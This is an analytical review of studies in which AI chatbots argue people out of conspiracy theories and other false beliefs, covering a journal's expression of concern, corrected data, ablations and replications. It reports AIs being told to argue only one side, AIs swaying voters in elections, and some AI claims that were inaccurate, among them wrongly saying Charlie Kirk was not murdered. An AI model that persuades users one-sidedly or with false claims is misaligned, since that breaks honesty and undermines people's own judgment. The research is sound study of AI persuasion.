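In June 2026, *Science*, which published the study, issued an expression of concern, a notice that alerts readers to a possible problem while the journal evaluates it. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* describes two faults that made some of the article's exact values hard to reproduce. The screening criteria in the article did not match those in the published analysis code, and a code-merging error had added extraneous spliced rows to the public dataset.

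Costello and colleagues redid the analysis from the raw data and gave it to *Science*. They reported that the new results matched the originals in direction, size and statistical significance. *Science* was still evaluating the results when it issued the notice. Costello told Retraction Watch (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*) that none of the findings or conclusions would change.

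Costello and colleagues then released corrected data on 29 September 2026.

| | 2024 article | Corrected release |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, people after screening | 774 | 748 |
| Second experiment, people after screening | 1,553 | 1,346 |
| Total in the abstract | 2,190 | 2,044 |
| Reduction in belief | about 20% | about 20% |

The corrected samples add up to 2,094, and the total of 2,044 includes only people with ratings from both before and after the conversation. The 2024 samples add up to 2,327, which did not match the total in the abstract even then.

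Readers could have noticed part of the screening problem in 2024. Costello and colleagues wrote that they had excluded people who found the AI's one-sentence summary inaccurate, about 9.4% of those in the second experiment. But they reached their count of 1,553 by subtracting only people who gave no genuine conspiracy theory or rated theirs below 50. Their counts of men, women and others for the same experiment add up to 1,407, or 90.6% of 1,553, which is the share that would remain if they had excluded people with inaccurate summaries from the gender counts but not from the total. The corrected figure of 1,346 is lower still, so this can't fully explain the problem.

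The new abstract keeps all of the original conclusions. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect was still present two months later. It held across many kinds of theory and among people with deeply entrenched beliefs, and it extended to unrelated theories and behavioural intentions. The accompanying summary doesn't give new values for the individual effects, so those quoted here, including the subgroup effects, are from 2024. Their margins of error may change slightly even where the estimates don't. The corrected analysis uses the conventional standard errors from the original code, whereas the article had described standard errors that are robust to unequal variance.

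If the correction removed 207 people from the second experiment, spread evenly over both groups, and the AI had twice as large an effect on them as on everyone else, the effect among the remaining people would be 10.9 points instead of 12.3. Even under this rather extreme assumption, most of the main result remains. Results for small subgroups are less secure, because a few records can change them more.

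### Firm and important beliefs

If conspiracy theories meet a psychological need, the AI should have failed with the people most attached to theirs. Costello and colleagues looked at attachment in three ways.

The dialogue's effect followed a U-shaped curve as initial belief increased, but allowing for this curve explained only another 0.2% of the variation in people's later ratings. As expected, the dialogue had less effect on people who considered the theory more important to their view of the world. Among those who gave the theory the highest score for importance, the dialogue still lowered belief by 5.8 points more than the control conversation (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 11.4). A general tendency to believe conspiracy theories did not significantly change the effect. Among people in the top tenth on this measure, who endorsed nearly all of the 15 theories listed, the dialogue lowered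 belief by 9.1 points (2.7 to 15.4).

These results count against the idea that facts cannot persuade committed believers at all. But the effect on people who considered their theory extremely important was less than half of the average effect in either experiment, and its confidence interval almost includes zero. A correction could change whether this subgroup result is statistically significant. The abstract's phrase "even among participants with deeply entrenched beliefs" fairly describes whose beliefs changed, but it omits how much smaller the change was for some of them.

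Costello and colleagues also used a causal forest, a machine-learning method that estimates how an effect varies with people's measured characteristics. They estimated that belief fell for every type of person the method could distinguish, by between 6.6 and 20.5 points. This is better evidence against backfire than a single average, but the method could still miss people whose belief rose for a reason the survey didn't measure.

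### Other theories and intended behaviour

In the first experiment, participants rated the 15 well-known theories again after the conversation. Costello and colleagues excluded any theory that matched the one the participant had discussed. Average belief in the others fell by 3.1 points after an AI dialogue and rose by 1.6 points after a control conversation. Among theories that a participant had rated above 50 at the start, belief fell by 9.4 points in the dialogue group and 3.3 points in the control group.

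The control group's fall in the second analysis is consistent with regression to the mean, since that analysis selects theories with high first ratings. Subtracting the control group's change leaves an effect of about 5 points in the first analysis and 6 in the second, roughly a third of the effect on the theory people had discussed.

People may have applied what they learned from one argument to other theories. Someone who has just heard an ordinary explanation for the Kennedy assassination might find it easier to imagine one for the death of Princess Diana. Or the dialogue may have made them more doubtful about conspiracy claims in general, including true ones. The list also contained three real conspiracies, among them MK Ultra, the CIA's secret programme of mind-control experiments. The gap between ratings of the true and false items widened by 1.5 points more in the dialogue group, which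 was not quite significant (p = .056). This weakly suggests that people became better at telling true conspiracies from false ones, but three true items are too few to be sure.

In the second experiment, participants reported what they intended to do. After an AI dialogue, they were more willing to ignore or unfollow social media accounts that promoted their theory (by 0.39 standard deviations) and to ignore or argue against other believers (by 0.42). They were slightly less willing to join a protest in support of the theory, but this difference was not significant, and few people had wanted to protest to begin with. The protest data come only from the second of the experiment's two rounds, because the question in the first round did not make clear whether the protest was for or against the theory.

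Costello and colleagues also tried to measure something closer to an action. They had GPT-4 Turbo write a petition against each participant's theory and asked the participant to sign it. Crowd workers judged that only about half of the petitions opposed the theory, so Costello and colleagues dropped the measure. One petition, written for a participant who thought the government was hiding aliens, called for more government transparency about aliens, which a believer would happily sign. The remaining results concern what people said they would do when asked minutes after the conversation, and some may well have changed their minds the next time they saw an interesting post.

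### Whether the AI told the truth

An AI could lower belief in a false theory by inventing evidence against it, so Costello and colleagues hired a professional fact-checker to examine all 128 claims their AI made in example conversations about 11 common types of theory. The fact-checker rated 127 claims as true and one as misleading, and found no political bias.

If the 128 claims were a random sample, finding no false ones would mean that the true rate of falsehoods was probably below about 2.3% (3/128, a standard rule of thumb for 95% confidence). The real uncertainty is larger, because claims from the same conversation are not independent and Costello and colleagues chose the conversations as representative examples, not at random. The fact-check also covered each claim separately, so it did not test whether the claims together gave a one-sided picture, which was a risk because the AI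 had instructions to argue only one side.

About 1.2% of the 1,553 participants in the second experiment named a conspiracy that had really happened. The AI dialogue did not lower their belief on average. The estimate was a rise of 6.5 points, with a confidence interval from −39 to 52. Costello and colleagues report that this result differed significantly from the effect on other theories. However, this group had fewer than 20 people, far too few to show that an AI instructed to persuade people fails when they are right.

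### Tests on new data

The September 2026 release reanalyses the same conversations, so it can correct mistakes in the original analysis but not an unlucky sample. Some data from other people exist, and they are a better test of whether the original result was due to chance.

In the 2024 article, Costello and colleagues also repeated the procedure with participants from Lucid, a supplier whose respondents tend to pay less attention to surveys. Only 211 of 901 people passed the attention checks, and 101 of them had a suitable theory. Their belief fell by 11.0 points, but there was no control group, so some of this may be regression to the mean. The second experiment in *Just the Facts*, which used GPT-5.2 and had a control group, is much stronger evidence.

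Dollman's analysis, subtitled "Replicating Costello, Rand, Pennycook (2024)", uses data from visitors to debunkbot.com rather than the 2024 data. Costello's team had set up the site before news coverage of their article began, and Costello supplied the data. Of the people who finished a conversation, 61% became less certain of their theory, 23% did not change and 17% became more certain. There was no control group, which weakens the evidence for backfire as much as the evidence for persuasion.

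The visitors were also unusual. They were 89% white, 68% were Democrats or leaned Democratic, and more of them reported having a doctorate than having only a high school diploma. The most common pair of answers, given by 9% of people, was 100 before and 100 after. Another 6% answered 0 both times, which means they never believed the theory they had entered. Dollman suspects some were trolling. The site does show that some people will argue with a debunking AI without being paid, but the great majority of those who opened the page never finished a conversation.

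The political scientist Brendan Nyhan, whose early work raised the worry about backfire, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College. His report carries some weight because he has publicly revised his own claims. But he did not describe the experiments or give the size of the effects, so we can't tell from his statement whether 12 or 17 points is typical.

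The most informative outside test comes from Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*. They followed the 2024 design but limited the topic to conspiracy theories about COVID-19, reasoning that people may resist more when a theory concerns their own health. Belief fell by 7.1 points among participants who knew they were talking to an AI and rose by 0.8 in the control group, an effect of 7.9 points (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 10.4). Twelve percent of the dialogue group ended below the midpoint, compared with fewer than 1% of the control group. Another group, who thought their partner was human, changed their minds more.

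Ballot and colleagues report d = 0.63 and place it at the lower end of the 2024 range, but this overstates their effect relative to the 2024 ones. Their d matches the 7.9 points divided by the typical spread of people's *changes* in belief, about 12.5 points, whereas the 2024 values used the spread of first ratings. In points, their effect is about two-thirds of the smaller 2024 estimate and less than half of the larger one. The topic may explain some of this difference. Among the 2024 participants who named a COVID-19 theory, the effect was 11.8 points, and its confidence interval (7.0 to 16.6) overlaps with Ballot and colleagues' interval. An independent team has therefore confirmed that the dialogues lower belief, but a 20% reduction is probably too much to expect on every topic.

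### Rating an AI's summary of one's own view

Participants rated a sentence that an LLM had written, which may not have matched their beliefs exactly, though most accepted it as accurate. Costello and colleagues raise a subtler problem in *Just the Facts*. The sentence often included the evidence that a participant had cited, even though the 2024 instructions told the LLM to leave it out. For example, if the sentence was "The CIA killed Kennedy, as the number of shots proves," a participant who learned that one gunman could have fired all the shots might lower their rating a lot and still be sure that the CIA did it.

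The timing is also a problem, because people rated the sentence just after writing out their reasons, and writing them out may have changed how sure they felt. We can check both problems in the first experiment, where 303 participants named a theory that closely resembled one on the list of 15. They had rated the listed version, whose wording the researchers had fixed in advance, before they wrote anything about their own theory. The AI dialogue lowered belief in the listed version by 12.0 points more than the control conversation did.

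This is smaller than the 16.8 points for the whole experiment. The AI-written sentence may have added to the effect, or the people with well-known theories may have been harder to persuade. Either way, most of the effect remains, and it also persisted when the later experiments in *Just the Facts* changed the wording and timing of the first rating.

### Who takes part in online experiments

Everyone in the 2024 experiments had signed up to do surveys for money and was willing to write several paragraphs about their beliefs. An LLM screened out people whose writing was incoherent or careless, and the second experiment excluded anyone on a phone. Only 1.8% of participants dropped out of the first experiment and 3.7% of the second, and dropout was no higher in the dialogue group. Random assignment makes the comparison between the groups fair, but we can't use it to draw conclusions about people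 who would refuse to talk to the AI.

It is also unclear how many participants would have described themselves as believers. In the first experiment, 72% counted as believing a conspiracy theory, compared with earlier estimates of up to about 50% for the American public. The question may have encouraged them, because it asked which theory they found credible without first asking whether there was one. The second experiment used a less leading question, and 65% still qualified. Their first ratings averaged about 81 out of 100, so they did more than half believe the theories they named. But the most common subject was the assassination of John F. Kennedy, and someone can be 90% sure that the CIA was involved but rarely think about it.

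Costello and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test people who are active in conspiracy groups. Such people could lose friends if they gave up the theory, a risk the typical participant did not face.

### Whether participants gave the answer they thought the researchers wanted

Experimenter demand is the tendency of participants to guess what a study is meant to show and respond accordingly. It is harder to rule out than regression to the mean, because the control group does not remove it. People in the dialogue group spent eight minutes reading arguments against their theory and then saw the same slider again, so they could easily have guessed which way the researchers hoped it would move. People in the control group, who had just discussed firefighters, had no such hint.

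One test in *Just the Facts* partly addresses whether participants were trying to please the researchers. Costello and colleagues told some participants before the dialogue that the AI would try to change their minds, and the effect was about as large as without this warning. If many participants were trying to please the researchers, the warning might have been expected to increase the effect. But the AI's aim was probably obvious to everyone after its first message, so participants may have learned nothing new from the warning.

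Another condition provides better evidence about demand effects, although it was designed for a different purpose. Costello and colleagues instructed the AI to persuade people without using facts or arguments. It still told them that their theory was false, so they could guess the aim just as easily, but their belief fell substantially less than when the AI could use facts and arguments. If demand alone explained the effect, belief would have fallen by a similar amount in both conditions. Demand could still contribute if people feel they ought to give way only after hearing a good argument, and politeness might explain part of the smaller fall without facts.

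The effect in the 2024 experiment was still present after two months, which is also evidence against the explanation that participants wanted to please the researchers, since that wish should be weaker by then. However, some people may have remembered their earlier answer and wanted to be consistent. Researchers could test this explanation directly by telling one randomly assigned group that they expect the dialogue to lower belief and another that they expect it to have no effect. If both groups received the same arguments, the difference in their ratings would show how much the researchers' stated expectations affect the results.

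## Which part of the AI dialogue changes minds

Someone who argues with an AI about the Kennedy assassination gets facts they may not have known, from a machine that may seem impartial, in a long and polite conversation. Any of these could weaken their belief in a conspiracy. It matters which one does, because a person or a leaflet could supply some of them but not others.

### Rival explanations

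The simplest explanation is that some believers revise their view because the AI answers their reasons with relevant facts and more ordinary explanations. If so, the facts should still work without the dialogue's other features.

People might instead defer to the AI. Participants in the 2024 experiments had read that it was neutral, and they may have lowered their ratings because an apparently impartial expert disagreed with them, regardless of its arguments. Warmth could also matter, since people who feel understood may be less defensive. Deep canvassing, in which campaigners hold long, respectful conversations with voters, has produced unusually lasting changes in attitude. It is also possible that participants lowered their ratings because three long replies wore them down.

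Part of the drop could also come from the measurement, since participants wrote out their evidence just before rating a sentence that often included it.

### Removing one feature at a time

In the first experiment of *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues randomly assigned 1,290 American believers to eight versions of a three-round conversation with GPT-4. Each version changed one thing about the standard dialogue.

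| Version | What changed | People | Fall in belief (points) | Difference from standard (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | – | 333 | 10.9 | – |
| No Facts | AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 129 | 3.8 | −7.2 (−11.4 to −2.8) |
| Just-the-Facts | AI told to inform, not persuade | 127 | 11.6 | +0.6 (−3.7 to 4.9) |
| Concise | AI told to keep its replies short | 137 | 13.8 | +2.7 (−1.5 to 6.9) |
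| Overt | Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 132 | 9.1 | −1.8 (−6.1 to 2.5) |
| Adversarial | Participants told that they would debate the AI | 131 | 11.9 | +0.7 (−3.6 to 4.9) |
| Abstracted Summary | Rated sentence left out the participant's evidence | 164 | 13.3 | +2.3 (−1.6 to 6.1) |
| Belief-First Rating | First rating came before participants set out their evidence | 137 | 10.3 | −0.8 (−4.9 to 3.4) |

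The last column adjusts for people's first ratings, so it differs slightly from simple subtraction. Only the No Facts version did clearly worse than the standard dialogue. The two changes to the rating procedure made no detectable difference, so the effect probably doesn't come mainly from how researchers measured belief.

Length does not explain the pattern either. The AI wrote 1,226 words per conversation in the standard version and 588 in the Concise version, which worked at least as well. It wrote 829 words in the No Facts version, which worked far less well. But the Concise replies still contained about two-thirds as many factual claims as the standard replies, in about half the words, so this version tested wordiness more than the amount of information.

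The Just-the-Facts and Concise versions also provide the best evidence on whether warmth helps change minds. When instructed to inform or to be brief, the AI mostly dropped the friendly material. Its first messages scored 1.4 and 1.1 standard deviations lower on building rapport and finding common ground, yet belief fell by about as much as usual. The No Facts version was as friendly as the standard one but reduced belief only a little.

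The Adversarial version is a weaker test of warmth than its name suggests, because only the participants were told to expect a debate. The AI had its usual instructions and remained polite, and its first messages did not differ measurably in style from those in the standard version.

### What the No Facts version removed

The "No Facts" version removed sources and reasoning as well as facts. Its instructions prohibited "rationality, counterevidence, critical thinking, alternative explanations", and any other persuasion based on reasons. The AI cited credible sources in 2% of its first messages, compared with 80% in the standard version. It made fewer than one specific, checkable claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. The experiment therefore can't show whether the facts, the sources or the reasoning mattered most.

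In their place, the AI compared theories about Kennedy to a game of telephone and asked a participant who blamed the US government for 9/11 to imagine the heartache of the victims' families. It used stories and appeals to feeling much more often than in the standard version. This material may have seemed evasive and caused some of the lost effect, since participants complained more often that the AI had strayed off the subject.

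The version meant to contain no arguments still included some. The AI told one participant, who believed that an ancient group controls society, that it is hard to keep a secret even among a few friends. This is a standard argument against large conspiracies, and that participant's belief fell from 75 to 50. If such lapses were common, a version with no arguments at all would have done even worse.

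The No Facts version is also the best test of deference, because the AI still had to make clear that it thought the theory was false. If participants were only deferring to a machine, its verdict should have been enough to produce the full effect. The first experiment had no control conversation, but belief fell by 1.4 points in the second experiment's control group. Subtracting that from the first experiment's results leaves an effect of about 2.4 points without arguments and 9.5 with them. The 2.4 points would include any effect of deference to the verdict, warmth and a wish to please the researchers.

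Trust can still matter indirectly. Someone who reads that the Apollo flag had a rod along its top edge will rarely check this during a survey, so the fact helps only if they believe the AI. People who trusted AI more changed their minds somewhat more, although the effect was also large among people who trusted it less. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that an LLM is less persuasive when people think it is politically biased.

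### How much the other comparisons rule out

A feature could matter even if the comparison detected no difference. Each comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 6 or 7 points, which is 53% to 63% of the standard effect. A feature responsible for a quarter of the effect would probably have gone undetected. The interval for the Overt version includes a loss of more than half the effect.

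Costello and colleagues also estimated the average difference between the standard dialogue and the six versions that worked about as well, which was 0.6 points in favour of the changed versions (confidence interval −2.1 to 3.3). On average, these changes reduced the effect by at most about a fifth. One feature could still help and another hurt, because opposite effects can cancel out in an average.

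Changing one feature at a time can also miss features that substitute for one another. If a friendly tone and a thorough reply can each make up for the lack of the other, removing either one will change little. An AI that gave short, cold replies might do much worse, but Costello and colleagues did not test combinations.

The Overt version has a more specific weakness. Its instructions told participants that the AI would try to persuade them that their theory was untrue, but also asked them to remember that it was "neutral and non-judgmental", which they may have believed. The result therefore shows that announcing the aim did not greatly reduce the effect, but it does not show what happens when the AI no longer seems neutral.

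### A single message

In the second experiment, Costello and colleagues tested whether the conversation is needed. Some of the 903 participants had the standard three-round dialogue with GPT-5.2, and others read one message in which it answered the reasons they had written down. The control group talked to the AI about an unrelated topic, as in 2024.

| | Dialogue | Single message | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
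| People | 336 | 364 | 203 |
| Mean belief before | 80.5 | 80.8 | 80.6 |
| Mean belief after | 65.9 | 69.1 | 79.2 |
| Fall in belief | 14.6 | 11.8 | 1.4 |
| Ended below the midpoint, of those who began above it | 23.1% | 16.8% | 1.5% |

Once the control group's change is subtracted, the single message had an estimated 79% of the dialogue's effect (95% credible interval 58% to 101%). The difference was not significant (p = .081), but under Costello and colleagues' model there is a 97% chance that the dialogue works better and only a 7% chance that it works better by more than 5 points.

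Dropout may exaggerate the dialogue's advantage a little. About 5% of people assigned to the dialogue left after starting it, compared with under 1% of those assigned to the single message. If the people who left did not change their beliefs, the gap shrinks from 2.9 points to 2.2.

The dialogue contained about 44 factual claims on average and the single message about 19, so the later rounds more than doubled the number of claims but produced a modest gain. Those rounds may have helped because people could object and get an answer, or just because they heard more arguments. Testing a single message as long as the whole dialogue would have separated these explanations.

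Belief fell by 14.6 points in the standard dialogue here, compared with 10.9 in the first experiment. The newer LLM may have produced better arguments, but the participants also differed, with far more Republicans this time, and the experiments didn't randomly assign people to one LLM or the other.

### What the AI wrote

Costello and colleagues also used other LLMs to label the conversations. GPT-4o rated the AI's first messages on 16 persuasion strategies, such as citing experts or telling stories. Ratings of similar strategies were often correlated, so the researchers combined the strategies into five groups. They then estimated how belief change varied with each group, holding the other groups and the version of the dialogue constant.

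| Strategy group | Extra fall in belief per standard deviation (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Facts and evidence | 4.9 (2.3 to 7.3) |
| Sources and experts | 3.2 (1.4 to 5.2) |
| Rapport and common ground | −0.1 (−2.2 to 1.9) |
| Harms and empathy | −0.8 (−2.6 to 0.9) |
| Stories and metaphors | −1.1 (−2.9 to 0.8) |

This fits the experiment well, but it is correlational. Within each version, the AI chose its strategies partly in response to what the participant had written, so they were not randomly assigned. A participant who writes that "they" control everything gives the AI nothing specific to rebut, unlike one who cites the melting point of steel, and may also be harder to persuade for other reasons.

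The statistical model behind these estimates also handles the No Facts version poorly. It implies that the change in strategies should have caused a 16-point loss, about twice the actual loss, and offsets the difference with an unexplained benefit of nearly 8 points for that version. The No Facts messages scored so low on evidence that the model had to extrapolate far beyond the usual range, so the estimates are unlikely to be exact.

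The label "facts and evidence" is also slightly misleading, because the ratings grouped under it measure something closer to rebuttal than to the number of facts presented. The ratings that contributed most were for offering alternative explanations, pointing out inconsistencies, and presenting conflicting evidence. In the standard dialogues, first messages that scored higher on this group tended to contain fewer specific factual claims (a correlation of −0.30).

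In a separate analysis, GPT-4.1 extracted more than 58,000 claims from the two experiments, and another LLM sorted them by type. The number of specific empirical claims in a conversation had no detectable relationship with belief change. Ten more such claims went with anything from one point less belief change to one point more. But belief fell by 1.5 points more for every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of claims about what would follow if the theory were true, such as that thousands of people would have had to keep a faked moon landing secret for 50 years. It fell by 2.0 points less for the same increase in the share of moral and political claims, though this may partly reflect the No Facts version, in which such claims were unusually common.

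Facts seem to help when they answer the person's reasons, but adding more facts may not. Costello and colleagues, however, cite a large British study of political opinions by Hackenburg and co-authors, in which telling an AI to use many facts was the most effective strategy for changing people's minds. Both findings can be right, because believers in a conspiracy theory have usually given one or two main reasons, while a political opinion can rest on many considerations.

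Participants' explanations also suggest that the arguments changed their minds. In the first experiment, people whose belief had fallen mostly credited facts, evidence and logic, while those who were unmoved often found the replies shallow or biased. About 35% of all explanations in the versions with arguments praised the AI's evidence or reasoning, compared with 5% in the No Facts version. However, the survey asked people whose belief had fallen what they had found persuasive "about the AI's comments". That wording encourages them to name an argument, and few would answer that they had deferred to a machine or got tired of reading.

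### The same test in two elections

Conspiracy theories make factual claims, so it may not be surprising that facts matter in dialogues about them. A preference for a political candidate also depends on values and loyalty. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, removed facts from AI conversations before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. In each country, they randomly assigned people to an AI that argued for one of the two leading candidates, then measured participants' preferences on a scale from 0 (one candidate) to 100 (the other).

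| | Canada | Poland |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,530 | 2,118 |
| Gap between the groups, standard AI | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Reduction in the gap without facts (95% interval) | 5.9 (2.5 to 9.3) | 7.7 (3.7 to 11.8) |
| Remaining gap | 4.2 | 2.2 |

These gaps are between two groups that the AIs pushed in opposite directions, so the effect of one AI compared with no persuasion would be smaller. Removing facts eliminated 59% of the gap in Canada and 78% in Poland. These reductions are close to the 66% loss in the first experiment of *Just the Facts*, although the topics and outcomes were very different.

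The results for voting intentions are less consistent. In Canada, the AI supporting Pierre Poilievre won over significantly fewer voters when it argued without facts, but the drop for Mark Carney was not significant (p = .079). In Poland, removing facts made no significant difference to either candidate's support in the first round. A choice between candidates is a cruder measure than a 100-point scale, so a real drop is easier to miss.

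Inaccurate claims can also persuade. Lin and colleagues report that some of the AIs' claims were inaccurate, and a participant who can't tell which ones are may treat an invented statistic like a real one.

### Whether tailoring and conversation add anything

Neither experiment in *Just the Facts* included an untailored message. The single message responded to each participant's own reasons, so the results show that much of the effect remains without conversation. They do not show that a standard text about the same theory would be less effective. The original hypothesis, that earlier corrections failed because they were not tailored, is still largely untested for conspiracy theories.

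Evidence from other topics provides little support for tailoring. In Poland, Lin and colleagues also tried an AI that did not personalise its arguments. The gap between the candidates' groups was 1.6 points smaller without personalisation, with an interval from 6.0 points smaller to 2.9 points larger, so personalisation could account for none of the gap or more than half of it. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, compared generic LLM messages on controversial American issues with customised messages and interactive exchanges. Neither was clearly more persuasive than the generic message.

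Altay, Schwartz and colleagues found a similar result for conversation with an earlier chatbot, in *Scaling up interactive argumentation by providing counterarguments with a chatbot*. They tried to improve attitudes towards genetically modified food. Telling participants only that scientists agree it is safe helped a little. Giving them good replies to the most common objections helped much more, and it made no apparent difference whether they saw all the replies at once or picked the ones that interested them from a chatbot. The prebunking articles that did at least as well as a chatbot before the 2024 US election fit the same pattern.

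These results may not transfer to conspiracy theories, because people's objections to genetically modified food are fairly predictable. An author can tailor a page in advance by answering the ten most common objections, which will cover most readers' concerns, and readers can skip whatever doesn't apply to them.

Conspiracy theories vary more. Costello and colleagues used software to group the theories that participants had named, and it found 18 recurring topics, such as the moon landing and the death of Jeffrey Epstein. About 41% of the theories fit none of them. A library of 18 good articles, one for each topic, would therefore have had no obvious match for about four in ten participants. For the popular theories, though, a well-written article might work almost as well as the AI's single message.

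### What a well-informed person could supply

Costello and colleagues suggest that people might be about as effective as the AI if they could supply comparable evidence. This is an inference, because an AI delivered all the counterarguments in their experiments. They cite an experiment by Boissin and co-authors (2025) in which belief fell by about as much when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. That makes the effect less likely to depend on the "AI" label, but an LLM still wrote the arguments.

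Direct comparisons of AI and human persuaders give mixed results. A meta-analysis of 121 experiments by Huang and Wang, summarised in *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns*, found no difference in how well the two changed attitudes. However, FBK Magazine describes an experiment in which 900 Americans debated assigned topics with either GPT-4 or another person, and the AI could outperform the human debaters. Those debaters probably lacked the advantage in question, special knowledge of their topics.

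In the Concise version, the AI wrote 588 words over three replies, with about 18 factual claims, 8 of them specific and checkable. That is a rough guide to what a human debunker would need. Someone who knows the Kennedy assassination well could write that much in a long lunch break, and could probably reuse most of it for the next believer. A friend might also have the believer's trust, which an AI may lack.

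The same person would be much less help to someone who believes that drug companies are hiding a cure for cancer. So the AI's advantage is mostly that it has a decent answer on almost any subject. The experiments give little reason to think that a machine has to deliver that answer once somebody has it.

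## Which beliefs, people and actions the effect reaches

If an AI dialogue works mainly because the LLM can answer a person's reasons for a belief, it should work on any false belief that has a good answer, and less well where nobody yet knows the facts. Researchers have since tried it on conspiracy theories about recent news, antisemitism, election fraud, climate change and vaccines. Many of these trials also gave some participants a fact sheet or leaflet, which the 2024 experiments did not.

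### Theories about last week's news

An LLM can draw on sixty years of writing about the Kennedy assassination, but it had few facts to use against theories about the July 2024 shooting at Donald Trump, because the public knew almost nothing about the gunman's motives. Costello and colleagues ran an experiment with 789 American adults 3 to 11 days after that shooting. They ran another in September 2025, about a week after the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, when somewhat more information was available. They analysed the people whose account of the event an LLM judged conspiratorial or possibly conspiratorial, 472 in the first experiment and 1,042 in the second.

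Half of the participants talked to one of Google's Gemini models, which tried to argue them out of their theory. A quarter debated cats and dogs with it, and a quarter read a list of 15 fact-checked points about the event. Compared with the pet debate, the AI dialogue lowered belief in people's own theories by 7.0 points after the attempt on Trump's life and by 7.5 after the killing of Kirk. It lowered belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points more than the fact list did, so the list reduced it by only about one point compared with the pet debate.

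These effects are roughly half the size of those in the 2024 experiments, perhaps partly because people were less sure of these new theories. The shortage of facts seems to have changed what the AI wrote more than how well it worked. In dialogues about the attempt on Trump, the share of its sentences that relied on logic and evidence was 9.7 percentage points lower than in dialogues about classic theories. It more often stressed how little anyone knew, asked questions, or recommended credible sources. In dialogues about Kirk, its mix of strategies was close to the usual one.

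Saying "we don't know yet" may therefore be a decent answer to a theory that also has little evidence behind it. The comparison is loose, though, because the two experiments used different versions of Gemini. The dialogue also raised trust in the official explanation of Kirk's death by 5.1 points, but it did not raise trust in the official explanation of the attempt on Trump. People in the Trump experiment seem to have become less sure of their theory without coming to believe another account.

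The AI also made factual errors because the events were recent. In 34 conversations, it wrongly claimed that Kirk had not been murdered, which a believer in a cover-up could easily take as proof. In the Trump experiment, 32 people quit the AI dialogue, compared with 3 in the pet debate and none who read the fact list. Under worst-case assumptions about who left, the dialogue may have been no better than the list in that experiment, but the Kirk result holds under the same check. The evidence that the dialogue made people less suspicious about later events was mixed.

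### Antisemitism and stolen elections

People may believe a conspiracy theory about Jews out of prejudice as much as factual error, so facts might not change their minds. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, tested this in January 2025 with 1,224 Americans who believed at least one of six such theories, for example that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events. Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued against the belief with one group and discussed working from home with a control group. A third group had the control conversation and then read that an AI had judged their belief to be a conspiracy theory, and that conspiracy theories are dangerous.

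The dialogue lowered belief by 13.1 points more than the control conversation (95% confidence interval 10.5 to 15.7) and by 9.3 points more than the bare verdict. The verdict alone therefore lowered belief by about 4 points more than the control. People who read the verdict could easily guess what the researchers hoped to see, so its smaller effect is some of the better evidence that a wish to please the researchers does not explain most of the dialogue's effect.

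Attitudes changed much less. Across all participants, the dialogue had no significant effect on how favourably they rated Jews (0.95 points, −0.59 to 2.49). But in a subgroup analysis that Rabb and colleagues had planned in advance, it raised the rating by 7.3 points more than the control conversation did (3.5 to 11.2) among the 266 people who began with an unfavourable view. The average change among everyone else was therefore about −1 point, which is probably noise. The dialogue reduced belief in the antisemitic theories somewhat less among the people who were most hostile to Jews or who believed the theories most strongly.

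Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, studied claims of fraud in the 2020 US presidential election. In two experiments before the 2024 election, they recruited 1,802 Republicans who believed such claims. One AI tailored information to each person's claim, and another tailored its arguments to the person's values. Both reduced confidence in the claim compared with an unrelated conversation and with a simple statement that the claim was wrong. Their effects did not differ significantly.

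The strongest election deniers showed the largest drops, unlike the strongest believers in the antisemitism trial. But the deniers also had the most room to fall, and regression to the mean may have enlarged their drop. The result is good evidence that strong deniers can change their minds, but weaker evidence that the AI works best on them.

### Climate change

Doubts about climate change include factual errors, worries about cost and discouragement. In *Addressing climate change skepticism and inaction using human-AI dialogues* (2025), Czarnek and colleagues asked 1,947 people for their main reservation. The most common were that climate change has natural causes (15%), that the problem is overwhelming (10%) and that climate policies would harm the economy (8%). Participants then discussed their reservation with an LLM, discussed something unrelated, or read about the scientific consensus.

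The AI dialogue substantially reduced people's conviction in their reservations, while the consensus message had no significant effect on it. The consensus message was a weak comparison, however, because someone who worries about the cost of climate policy may already accept the consensus. Both had small effects on general climate attitudes, but the dialogue's were larger, especially on willingness to make sacrifices.

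In *The promise and limitations of using GenAI to reduce climate skepticism*, Hornsey and colleagues in Australia report two experiments in which 949 and 333 people talked with ChatGPT. Participants' confidence in their original sceptical view fell a little in both experiments, but their general scepticism did not change consistently. Six rounds of conversation had no more benefit than three.

The two climate projects' results are more similar than their conclusions suggest, since both found small effects on general attitudes. As with attitudes toward Jews, the dialogue mainly changes belief in the specific claim discussed and has much less effect on a person's wider outlook.

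### Vaccines and the ordinary leaflet

Health agencies already have leaflets, so a chatbot is only worth adding if it does something the leaflets don't. *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2026) compared the two for the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes nearly all cervical cancer. In spring 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 1,297 parents in the US, Canada and the UK to one of four groups. One group received no message, and another read their government's material for at least three minutes. The other two chatted with GPT-4o for at least three minutes, one with its default style and the other with replies kept under three sentences.

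All three treatments raised parents' stated intention to vaccinate. The effect was d = 0.53 for the official material, 0.48 for the default chatbot and 0.33 for the brief chatbot. *Conversations with AI Chatbots Increase Short-Term Vaccine Intentions* (2025), an earlier analysis of 930 parents from the trial, reported these effects as about 12, 10 and 7 points out of 100, and found that the brief chatbot did significantly worse than the official material.

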